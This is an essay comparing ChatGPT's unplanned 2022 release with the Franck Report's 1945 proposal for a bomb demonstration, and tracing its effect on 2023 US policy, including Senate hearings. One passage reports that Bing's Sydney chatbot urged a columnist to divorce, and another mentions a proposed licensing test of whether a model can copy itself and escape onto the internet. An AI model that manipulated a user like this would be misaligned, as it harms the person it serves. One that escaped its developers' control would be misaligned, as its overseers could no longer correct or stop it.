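# ChatGPT's release as an unplanned public demonstration and its effect on AI policy in 2023

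## What the Franck scientists wanted a demonstration to do

ChatGPT is a program that answers typed questions and writes text on request. The American company OpenAI put it online on 30 November 2022, and a burst of government activity on artificial intelligence followed in Washington, Brussels and London during 2023. Nobody had planned the release as a warning, but it had the effect of a demonstration, an event that shows people what a technology can do before it causes a disaster.

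In June 1945 seven scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, urged their government to demonstrate the bomb to the world on uninhabited land before using it on a city. The government declined. But the scientists had to work out what a demonstration would need to include to change anything, and their reasoning offers a standard for judging ChatGPT's release, which nobody planned as a demonstration.

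### The argument from Chicago

The seven scientists belonged to the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago. Burr explains in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005) that the laboratory's name was a cover for the work of producing the bomb's fuel. Their chairman, James Franck, was a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and a refugee from Europe. He directed the laboratory's chemistry division, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011). The others were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. Rabinowitch drafted the report and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan.

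The Franck scientists were responding to the conclusions of the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators that the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had formed in May to advise on the use of the bomb and on policy after the war. According to the US Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested at the committee's meeting on 31 May that a demonstration might convince Japan to surrender. The committee rejected the idea because the bomb might fail to explode, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and the weapon would lose its shock value. It preferred an attack without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Arthur Compton, the director of the Chicago laboratory, briefed his scientists on these conclusions on 2 June, and they finished their reply nine days later.

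*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) started from the claim that the bomb could not stay secret for more than a few years. British scientists already knew the basic physics, the French would catch up quickly, and Soviet scientists had understood the essentials in 1940. The United States could not monopolize the world's uranium, since a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. Building more bombs than anyone else would not bring safety either, because a rival who expects to lose a long contest has a reason to strike first, by surprise. Ten tons of atomic explosive would be enough to destroy the industry and most of the population across 500 square miles or more. Short of international control, the only protection Franck and his six colleagues could think of was to scatter America's cities and factories across the continent.

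The remaining option was an agreement between states. Franck and colleagues assumed that every major power would want one because it would dread losing its cities. They thought "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way. The rest of their proposal depends on this diagnosis. If trust was lacking, the way the United States first revealed the bomb might decide whether anyone would negotiate with it. Dropping a secretly built bomb without notice would shock the Soviet Union, neutral countries and even allies, and the United States would then have great difficulty persuading them that it wanted the weapon abolished. Military censors inked out a sentence that put this fear more bluntly. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, deciphered it from the copy in the National Archives as saying that unannounced use might lead other nations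 to "regard us as a nascent Germany", though he was not fully certain of the word "nascent".

The Chicago report, dated 11 June 1945, therefore proposed that the first explosion take place in a desert or on a barren island, "before the eyes of representatives of all United Nations". At the time, that name still referred chiefly to the wartime alliance. The United Nations traces it to a declaration that 26 governments fighting the Axis signed on 1 January 1942. Fifty countries signed the organisation's Charter on 26 June 1945, according to its *Preparatory Years*. The proposed audience thus included the Soviet Union, a member of the alliance and the likely future rival, but not Japan, the current enemy.

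The United States could then tell this audience, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." It would declare itself ready to give up using the bomb and to join other nations in supervising it. (In an edited text, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), America would renounce the weapon if other nations did the same, a condition the original lacks.) The explosion would show American power, which nobody was going to doubt for long. Franck and colleagues worried instead that people would doubt American intentions, and the restraint was meant to answer that doubt.

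They also outlined two ways supervision might work. An international board could post agents at uranium mines and ration the ore so tightly that no country could separate enough material for bombs, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Or states could produce as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound mined, which would require more trust. Either way, a treaty would be worthless without real inspection. (In 2023 several people proposed an international agency for AI on a nuclear model.) The seven also left open the possibility of bombing Japan after the demonstration, perhaps following an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

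All of this assumed that international control was achievable. If it was not, the report advised the United States to forgo a demonstration and hide the bomb for as long as it could. Without an effective agreement, Franck and colleagues warned, an arms race would start "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon's existence. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. Secrecy would delay the race while America built a really substantial stockpile, which would take five or six more years.

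The Franck Report warned that even a peaceful demonstration on an island would set off an arms race unless agreement came immediately afterwards. An explosion that might win over a government willing to negotiate would also show every other government that the project was worth the money. The Department of Energy softens this warning by presenting the race as the inevitable result of bombing Japan without a demonstration first. The report also qualified its fallback, which was to wait. If the American public would not pay for further work on something it had never seen, or if news leaked out anyway, waiting could squander the lead and feed the distrust that the scientists hoped to avoid.

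### The Scientific Panel's reply

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide told him falsely that Stimson was out of town, and he left the report with one of Stimson's assistants. In a critical covering note, Compton wrote that the seven had not mentioned the lives that using the bomb would probably save, or that without its use in this war "the world would have no adequate warning" of what the next one would bring. Compton therefore saw an attack as the warning, and a demonstration on empty ground might not be one.

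Compton also sat on the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, with Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) notes that the panel existed partly to calm project scientists' growing discontent over military use. On 16 June the panel answered in a two-page report, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Interim Committee reaffirmed its earlier recommendation on 21 June. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

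The panel and the Franck group were mostly answering different questions, although their documents look like opposite answers to the same one. The panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, while Franck and colleagues asked whether it would make postwar control possible. Franck and colleagues had little hope of a quick surrender by any means. They doubted that even dropping the first bombs on Japan would break its resistance, since ordinary bombing had already reduced most of its major cities to ashes. Someone could consistently believe that an explosion on a desert island would not move the Japanese government and that it would improve the chances of a treaty with the Soviet Union. The objections of 31 May show the same difference in aim. Prisoners in the target area or a bomber shot down on the way would be problems for a demonstration that Japan knew about in advance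 and could reach, but hardly for one held before allied delegates in a desert. A bomb that failed to go off would have been an embarrassment anywhere.

The separation is not complete. Compton and colleagues opened by saying that the first use of the bomb should promote good international relations, and they recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about it beforehand and inviting suggestions for cooperation. They also reported that some colleagues thought military use would itself improve international prospects, and said they felt closer to that view. So they did disagree with the Franck scientists about the postwar world. But the panel gave no argument for its position, and the only test it explicitly applied to a demonstration was whether it would end the war. It also disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems.

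### Six features of a demonstration

A demonstration can fail one aim and serve another, so nobody can say whether one would work without knowing what it consists of. Six features are enough to describe a demonstration, and the two options the American government had in June 1945 differ on nearly all of them.

| Feature | The Chicago proposal | The attack the Interim Committee recommended |
|---|---|---|
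| Who stages it | The US government | The US government |
| Who watches | Delegates of all the United Nations | Japan's leaders first, then the world |
| What is shown | One explosion, together with American restraint | An explosion over a war plant and the homes around it |
| What harm it does | None intended | Mass death |
| What request comes with it | Join in international supervision | Surrender |
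| What follows | Talks, or an arms race if the talks fail | Peace, or more bombing |

The military's Target Committee wanted the first use of the weapon to be "sufficiently spectacular" for other countries to recognise its importance, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. But the attack came with no request for those countries to agree to. The request is probably the easiest of the six features to overlook. Franck and colleagues gave it a good deal of space because an audience that has seen something alarming and received no proposal will draw its own conclusions, and a natural one is to build the same thing.

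The third feature, what is shown, needs more care when the technology is software. Delegates on the island would have watched a single event that their hosts had chosen and timed. This is curated evidence, which also includes tests, briefings and any other staged showing that somebody selects to inform or persuade. The delegates could not have tried the bomb for themselves, as people more or less could with ChatGPT because of the kind of program it is.

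A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, is a program that continues text. It contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, which its developers tune using an enormous collection of writing. Given a passage, the program assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Training software compares these probabilities with the actual next word or fragment and shifts the numbers slightly to make it more probable. After a vast number of such corrections, the program can continue almost any passage plausibly. It can therefore answer questions and translate, since an answer is a plausible continuation of a question and a translation is a plausible continuation of "Here is the same letter in French". Further training on sample conversations and people's ratings of its replies makes it behave like an assistant rather than an autocomplete, though it can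 still produce plausible sentences that are false.

Nobody writes the program's abilities into it one at a time, so even its makers learn much of what it can do by trying it. Anyone with access can also run their own trial. A lawyer can ask about contracts, and a senator can ask for a speech. Hands-on experience means using a system oneself, with one's own questions, and no government could have offered that with an atomic bomb. It also gives the host less control over what the audience sees, for better or worse, since a person who asks only for limericks will base their view of the technology on limericks.

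### Attention, opinion and decision

The last feature, what follows, covers three kinds of effect that differ greatly in weight. Policy attention is the time and priority that officials give a subject. Hearings, bills, meetings and speeches are all signs of it, but it commits officials to little, since a legislature can discuss a subject for a year and pass nothing. Opinion is what officials or the public believe or want, and it can change without any official acting on it. A binding decision changes what the law requires or allows somebody to do. Statutes are binding decisions, and so are executive orders, the instructions that a US president gives to federal agencies, although a later president can revoke them. Voluntary commitments are not binding decisions, because they are public promises that companies make to a government and no law enforces them.

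Franck and colleagues wrote that once the American public learned what nuclear weapons could do, it would certainly support every attempt to make their use impossible. Their evidence was a set of recent polls in which Americans opposed using poison gas against Japan even if it would shorten the war. Those polls measured only opinion, and about a different weapon. Franck and colleagues said much less about how public support would lead to a treaty with inspectors, offering only preliminary suggestions and a call for statesmen and international lawyers to study the problem.

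Their own report received a little attention but changed no decision. Rabinowitch later recalled feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists. George Harrison, Stimson's assistant, did summarise their basic arguments for Stimson in a memorandum that Burr reproduces, but it is dated 26 June, five days after the Interim Committee had reaffirmed that the bomb should be used at the earliest opportunity.

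## The launch of ChatGPT and why nobody planned it as a warning

The Chicago scientists worked out in advance what to show their audience and what to ask of it afterwards. OpenAI made no such plan for ChatGPT. The company, then a San Francisco laboratory of around 300 people, had started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a commercial arm. When OpenAI put the chatbot online, it mostly hoped to find out what was wrong with it.

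### A project the company had nearly dropped

OpenAI had one of the world's most powerful language models, GPT-3 (2020), but Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that the company had trouble getting it to produce what users wanted. One team thought conversation might help, since a person's replies would give the program constant feedback, and in early 2022 it began building what became ChatGPT. The first outside testers were unenthusiastic because they were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI switched to expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data to train them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described the public release of the general chatbot as close to a last resort and admitted he had doubted it would work.

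Forbes gave a similar account in February 2023, which Willison (2025) quotes. It reported that OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022. The company changed course in November, after the specialised versions had failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had raised interest in AI. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told the magazine.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the release on Twitter on 30 November and called it an early demo with a lot of limitations. The Atlantic later reported, in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduces, that many employees did not notice the launch, including some in safety roles. Others had started a betting pool on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week. The highest guess, according to one employee, was 100,000. Brockman tweeted that a million people had used ChatGPT within five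 days. The phrase "low-key research preview" became a joke inside OpenAI, and employees put it on laptop stickers.

Companies have reason to enjoy telling stories of their own surprise, so the executives' later remarks call for some caution, though they are fairly consistent. Altman's tweet is better evidence because he wrote it on launch day. In January 2023 he said he would have expected about a tenth of the attention, which happens to match the top bet. According to Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one*, Brockman wrote on the first anniversary that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4, the more capable model released in March 2023.

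The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI seems to have known no more than the safety staff. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert who sat on the board from 2021 to 2023, said in an interview that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). She repeated the account in May 2026, in testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Toner herself apparently heard of the release less directly, after an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it, according to a Business Insider account quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

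A second former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Neither witness is neutral, since Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But their accounts agree on the main point. Toner presents the silence as part of a pattern of withholding information, though management may simply not have thought a research preview was worth mentioning. Either way, the board had no chance to discuss beforehand how governments might view ChatGPT.

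### Why GPT-3 had not had the same effect

Much of what astonished people in December 2022 already existed. According to Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, described the preview as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. According to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman said in January 2023 that the model had been in the company's API for about ten months. An API lets a programmer's software send text to the model and receive its reply. Altman was speaking loosely, since ChatGPT had some further training of its own. Still, anyone in government who wanted to know what language models could do might have learned a good deal in 2020.

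Part of the difference lay in that further training. GPT-3 only continued text, so it might follow a question with more questions, as on an exam paper, unless the user worded the opening carefully. OpenAI (2022) described how it trained ChatGPT to behave differently. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the program learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message from best to worst, and OpenAI used these rankings to build a reward model, a second program that scores any reply. Finally, the chatbot wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make higher-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI ran this process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, several times.

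OpenAI illustrated the result by comparing ChatGPT with InstructGPT, an earlier model that it had trained in nearly the same way to carry out single instructions. It asked both models about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT gave a cheerful account of the visit, as if it had happened. ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506, then described how he might have reacted to skyscrapers and smartphones.

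The comparison also shows that training to follow instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT already had most of that training and did not become a household name. In November OpenAI added a free web page where anyone could sign up and type in plain language. People could ask a follow-up question or complain about an answer without starting again. OpenAI in effect paid for this public demonstration. Altman put the computing cost at a few cents per interaction, which Kahn estimated came to many millions of dollars a month as the chatbot grew popular.

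Free public access was not enough by itself either, as a failure earlier that November suggests. Meta had released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and soon withdrew it. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reports that users had got it to write sober dissertations on land squid and on the health benefits of eating ground glass. ChatGPT also made things up, but Meta had promoted Galactica as an aid to researchers preparing papers, so people judged it as a source of fact, and it failed. OpenAI had promised little, and many of the first requests to ChatGPT were for things where invention did no harm or where the user could quickly check the result.

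Kahn's examples from the first 24 hours show how varied those requests were. A software executive had ChatGPT debug some code, a food blogger asked for a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies, an engineer wanted a script for an episode of *Seinfeld*, and a dermatologist at Stanford University asked medical questions. Users could test what the program could do without relying on OpenAI's claims. The dermatologist could judge the medical answers, for example, and the executive could run the code.

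Trying something once can mislead. Altman told an audience in January 2023 that systems like ChatGPT are "impressive but not robust". He said the first demo looks ready for use, and the weaknesses appear only after a hundred. Someone who spent ten minutes with ChatGPT before a meeting might therefore have thought more highly of it than someone who had used it every day for a month.

### Was it really unplanned?

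OpenAI did have a theory about releasing its systems, which it called iterative deployment. It would release them in stages, so that society could adapt and the company could learn from each stage before the next. The launch post described ChatGPT as the latest step in this practice and credited some of its safeguards to lessons from earlier models. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), OpenAI wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones it feared most.

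These statements are about what OpenAI would learn. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, makes the larger claim that gradual release gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand AI, to "personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems" and to put regulation in place. This comes close to a theory of demonstration, with hands-on experience in place of the explosion on the island. If OpenAI already held this view in November 2022 and acted on it, it would be wrong to call the release unplanned.

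Some evidence suggests that the release was meant to introduce the public to AI gradually, since OpenAI had staged releases before. In 2019 it at first published only a smaller version of GPT-2, citing fears that people would use the full model to generate deceptive or abusive text. The company has since called this "outsized caution", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagrees and says GPT-2's gradual release already reflected the iterative philosophy. Capital Brief's *OpenAI turned an accident into a $86 billion startup* goes further and describes the ChatGPT preview as an attempt to "drip feed awareness" of how advanced AI had become.

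The evidence from November 2022 is weaker. The launch post gave user feedback as the purpose and mentioned neither officials nor regulation. *Planning for AGI and beyond* came out almost three months later, when the size of the response was already clear. Its argument also depends on gradual release. OpenAI wanted society to adjust in small steps but got what Capital Brief called a tsunami. The doctrine explains why OpenAI was willing to release an imperfect chatbot to the public, but it does not explain the scale of what followed, which probably went against the doctrine.

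OpenAI released ChatGPT deliberately. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had trained a comparable chatbot called Sparrow, also with human feedback, and had decided on safety grounds not to release it, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. OpenAI could have done the same, but it may have had commercial reasons not to. Kahn notes that it was raising a large round of investment at the time, though the company says the timing was a coincidence. OpenAI may also have wanted to attract some attention with the chatbot, but nothing from the time suggests that it meant or expected to alarm a government.

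### How harmless it was

The Franck scientists proposed an island demonstration that was meant to harm no one, so they could separate showing the bomb from using it. OpenAI could not do the same with ChatGPT, because every trial was also a real use, and some of those uses went badly.

Within a day of its release, students were using ChatGPT for their homework. In May 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz apologised to a federal court in New York for citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Fortune reported that he claimed not to have known such a system could produce falsehoods. A few days later Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, barred lawyers from filing anything derived from generative AI in his court unless a human had checked it against reliable legal sources.

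OpenAI had disclosed this fault on the first day. The first limitation listed in its launch post was that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and the post gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check replies against. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. The sample conversations used in training could also mislead it, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while the trainers could write only what they themselves knew. The model could therefore learn to answer confidently when it lacked the relevant information. Schwartz was evidently unaware of the warning and learned about the problem only after it had affected him.

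These harms differ in kind from the ones that worried AI experts most in 2023. Altman had said in January that the worst case for AI was "lights-out for all of us", and other experts warned of human extinction that spring. They feared future systems too capable for anyone to control, whereas Schwartz got into trouble because ChatGPT was not capable enough. The harm fell on him and his client, and a court already had the means to catch and punish the mistake. Someone who had watched ChatGPT make up a court case might reasonably have concluded that the technology was too unreliable to threaten anybody's survival. The *Fortune* newsletter that reported Starr's order took roughly this view and recommended the order as an antidote to "hysteria" about AI killing everyone.

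ChatGPT was therefore slightly more harmful than the Chicago proposal, and far less harmful than the attack on Hiroshima. The dangers it revealed were mostly small and immediate, and had little to do with what experts feared most.

### How many people saw it

The analytics firm Similarweb, cited by Teo, estimated that more than 100 million people visited ChatGPT's website within two months. That figure is worldwide and includes people who visited only once. Surveys give a better idea of how many people in a particular country had used the program. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 14% of US adults had tried ChatGPT by March 2023 and about 18% by July, or about 36 million and 47 million of the country's roughly 260 million adults. That is a very large audience for a research preview, but more than four fifths of American adults had still never used ChatGPT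 while Congress and the White House were busy with it. Their opinions of it, if they had any, came from friends, colleagues or the news.

ChatGPT received heavy news coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined articles about AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. (The abstract describes a tenfold rise, but these averages give a factor of about 6.4.) At most of the sites, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT, and at the rest fewer did. Even if three quarters of all the later articles had mentioned it, about 210 a month would have been about AI without naming ChatGPT, well above the earlier average of 132, so interest in AI as a whole had grown.

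The tone changed as well. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label the situations described in sentences about AI, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after, and warnings became about three times as common relative to everything else. Two people then read 400 randomly chosen sentences with such labels, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from particular abuses such as fraud, but sentences about vague threats from AI also roughly doubled. Executives, national leaders and lawmakers appeared more often too, which suggests that AI was becoming a political subject.

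The increase may be somewhat exaggerated. Ryazanov and colleagues found their articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and only about 1% of the *Fox News* articles came from the first six months. *Fox News* is unlikely to have ignored AI so completely. The study also left out newspapers behind paywalls, such as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, which officials in Washington are perhaps more likely to read than the *Daily Mirror*. The second half of the study period ran to the end of May 2023, so it included GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the first expert warnings. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to show that ChatGPT caused the change in language, but the number of articles does start to jump around the end of November, when ChatGPT was the obvious new subject.

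### The launch as a demonstration

The launch of ChatGPT can be described with the same six features as the two options of June 1945, though some entries would have puzzled the Chicago scientists.

| Feature | The release of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Who stages it | A private company |
| Who watches | Anyone who signs up, and a larger public through the news |
| What is shown | Answers to each user's own questions, mistakes included |
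| What harm it does | None intended; cheating, fraud and invented citations in practice |
| What request comes with it | None to governments |
| What follows | A commercial race and a burst of policy attention |

The race that Franck and colleagues had feared did start, but among companies. Google reportedly declared an internal "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced a new investment of up to $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google and Amazon released rival chatbots by the end of that year.

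ChatGPT's release differed most from the Chicago proposal in that OpenAI asked nothing of any government. It did ask users to report false or harmful answers, and those who entered its feedback contest could win up to $500 in API credits.

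## The US Congress: many hearings and no general law

At a United States Senate hearing less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Altman asked for the creation of an agency to license the most capable AI models. Members of Congress had already tried the chatbot and watched Altman demonstrate it, and both experiences shaped the hearing.

### First uses in the House

In January 2023 two House Democrats used ChatGPT to write material for Congress. On 26 January Ted Lieu of California, who has a degree in computer science, introduced a non-binding resolution that ChatGPT had written. His office published the prompt and the result in *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Lieu had told ChatGPT that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and asked for a resolution supporting congressional attention to AI. It produced four clauses about AI's benefits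 and Congress's responsibilities, then a sentence in which the House supported keeping the technology safe and ethical. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *Introduction of First-Ever AI-Generated Federal Legislation* (2023) that the resolution was the first measure about AI in the new Congress. In the same week Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts read a one-minute floor speech written by ChatGPT, which announced a bill for a joint AI research centre with Israel.

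Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023) found Lieu's resolution indistinguishable from the work of congressional staff. A resolution is an easy test of ChatGPT, though, because it can consist entirely of sentiments that nobody opposes. Three days earlier, Lieu had opened a *New York Times* essay with a paragraph by ChatGPT about autonomous weapons roaming the streets, then argued in his own words for an agency to regulate AI. Auchincloss described his speech as a call to action. Both congressmen used ChatGPT to ask for action, whereas OpenAI had released it without making a request.

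In *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* (2024), Anna Lenhart, a former House technology adviser, recalls a different turning point. In February 2023, the *New York Times* ran a front-page conversation between its columnist Kevin Roose and Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Sydney had recommended that Roose get a divorce. In three years in Congress, Lenhart had seen technology journalism catch lawmakers' attention before, "but this was different". Some of the alarm in Congress therefore came from press coverage of a chatbot other than ChatGPT, rather than from first-hand use.

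### Altman's showings

Altman demonstrated ChatGPT to more than 20 lawmakers at a breakfast in the Capitol, and by June he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, according to the New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). At an off-the-record breakfast in January, apparently the same one, he also previewed GPT-4, which the public did not see until March.

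Altman gave his largest demonstration at a dinner for about 60 House members on 15 May, the night before the Senate hearing. Lieu hosted it with Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican who later became Speaker of the House. On a big screen, Altman asked ChatGPT to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, and then a speech for Johnson to introduce the bill. Lieu found the answers convincing, and the guests chuckled and raised their eyebrows. The demonstration and questions lasted two and a half hours.

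Unlike the public release, the dinner let OpenAI choose what lawmakers saw. The company had given lawmakers a demonstration before, in 2021, when its chief scientist presented the image generator DALL-E. This time Altman typed the prompts, and he kept to safe requests such as a bill to rename a post office, where a mistake would not have embarrassed anyone. Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, thought it very bad that the head of a company facing regulation "gets to present a magic show to the regulators" just before a hearing on how to regulate it, as Fung (2023) reported in *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress*. She added that politicians "must resist the urge to be impressed".

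Lawmakers regarded the sessions as education. Kevin McCarthy, then the Speaker, had already taken members to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a crash course in AI. He told Goba (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress*, that the briefings would continue so that everybody learned about it. Anna Eshoo, a co-chair of the AI Caucus, said after the dinner that members were learning a lot from Altman, whom she called forthcoming and not at all menacing, according to Axios (2023). Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told the New York Times that other witnesses came with talking points, while Altman was having a conversation.

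Much of this praise is for Altman's manner, which rather supports Bender. Her comparison with magic is less fair to the program, because a magician's audience cannot test the trick themselves, while any of the 60 guests could open the same web page the next morning and ask something Altman had not chosen. But they could not use a chatbot to check a forecast about future AI or an opinion about how to regulate it. On those subjects they depended on Altman, whose company would be subject to the rules they were discussing. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who was then at Stanford University, made the same point when she called him a stakeholder as well as an expert.

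### The hearing of 16 May

Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's panel on privacy, technology and the law, opened its hearing with a recording. The committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes the text. A voice that sounded like Blumenthal's warned about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and deepening inequality. He then explained that software trained on his floor speeches had cloned his voice, and that ChatGPT had written the remarks when asked how he would open the hearing. When Blumenthal asked ChatGPT why it had chosen those themes, its answer cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights.

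Blumenthal then asked what would have happened if the program had given him an endorsement of Ukraine's surrender or of Vladimir Putin. His demonstration was much closer to the Franck scientists' idea than the post office bill had been. He let his audience experience a harmless impersonation before discussing what Congress should do.

Other senators had also tested ChatGPT. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and her staff asked it for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in a church in Bloomington, and the tweet directed voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked it whether Congress should regulate it and got four arguments for and four against. She also asked for a song in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks and wanted to know who would own it. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said her staff had used it to write a speech in her style about the Supreme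 Court's abortion ruling, and that the speech was so good she almost wondered why she needed her staff.

The senators mostly tested ChatGPT on issues they already cared about. Klobuchar chaired the committee responsible for elections, and Blackburn represented Nashville's songwriters. Trying it themselves gave them vivid examples of familiar problems, some of them useful, since Altman could hardly deny that ChatGPT had made up an address. They learned little from these trials about whether a future system might escape human control.

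Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the panel, said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing" because the technology had not yet entered public consciousness. He took this as a sign of how quickly AI was changing. But GPT-3 and the model underlying ChatGPT both existed by May 2022, and public awareness had changed more than the technology, although GPT-4 was a real advance. Hawley's remark is unusually direct evidence that ChatGPT's release made a hearing possible, though it is only one senator's opening remark. Alex Padilla of California pointed out that AI was not new to government, business or the public, and that another Senate committee was discussing it that morning.

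Altman repeated OpenAI's case for gradual release to Chris Coons of Delaware. He said OpenAI put out systems while they were still weak and flawed to give people, institutions "and you all time to come to grips with this technology", and that building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would not go well. Franck and his colleagues had made a similar argument about the atomic bomb, but they did so before it was used.

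Hawley also asked whether AI would be more like the printing press, which spread knowledge and led to greater liberty, or the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He said nobody in the room knew. Altman favoured the printing press comparison in his opening statement. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina said the bomb had put a cloud over humanity, but nuclear power might help with climate change, and nobody can build a nuclear plant without a licence. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence too, and Altman said yes.

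### What a licence would have covered

John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for specific rules in plain English. Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. The agency would set safety standards, including tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent auditors would check whether the model met the standards.

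The difficulty was deciding which models would need a licence. Altman told Jon Ossoff of Georgia that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computation used in training, though regulators would have to adjust it as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Below the threshold, he said, there should be lighter rules for smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects, which let others download and modify their models.

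Hirono could not imagine a licensing scheme broad enough for everything a chatbot might do. Altman replied that licences were meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and not for what current models could do. The problems the senators had heard about, including the false polling place, the imitation songs and the cloned voice, all came from existing software, so Altman's agency would probably have prevented none of them. His proposal could still be sound, because rules for dangerous systems are most useful before anyone builds them. But trying ChatGPT did little to show senators why licensing was needed, so they had to take the reasons largely on trust.

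The other two witnesses proposed different remedies. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and saw no need for a new agency. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, wanted a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before a company could release a system to 100 million people. He said he had turned from technical writing to policy after Microsoft left Sydney online despite its obvious problems.

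Hawley distrusted agencies because, he said, the interests they regulate usually capture them. He suggested letting people who had suffered harm sue the companies. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade, but he also warned that heavy rules might do little except shut out small competitors. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, said Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

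These disagreements were friendly. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever pleading for regulation. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules himself, and Altman said he loved his current job. Fung attributed the mood partly to the hearing taking place before OpenAI or its technology had suffered any high-profile mishap. A demonstration is supposed to provide this kind of early warning, but lawmakers also have less reason to hurry when they have seen no disaster.

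### Forums, a framework and 181 bills

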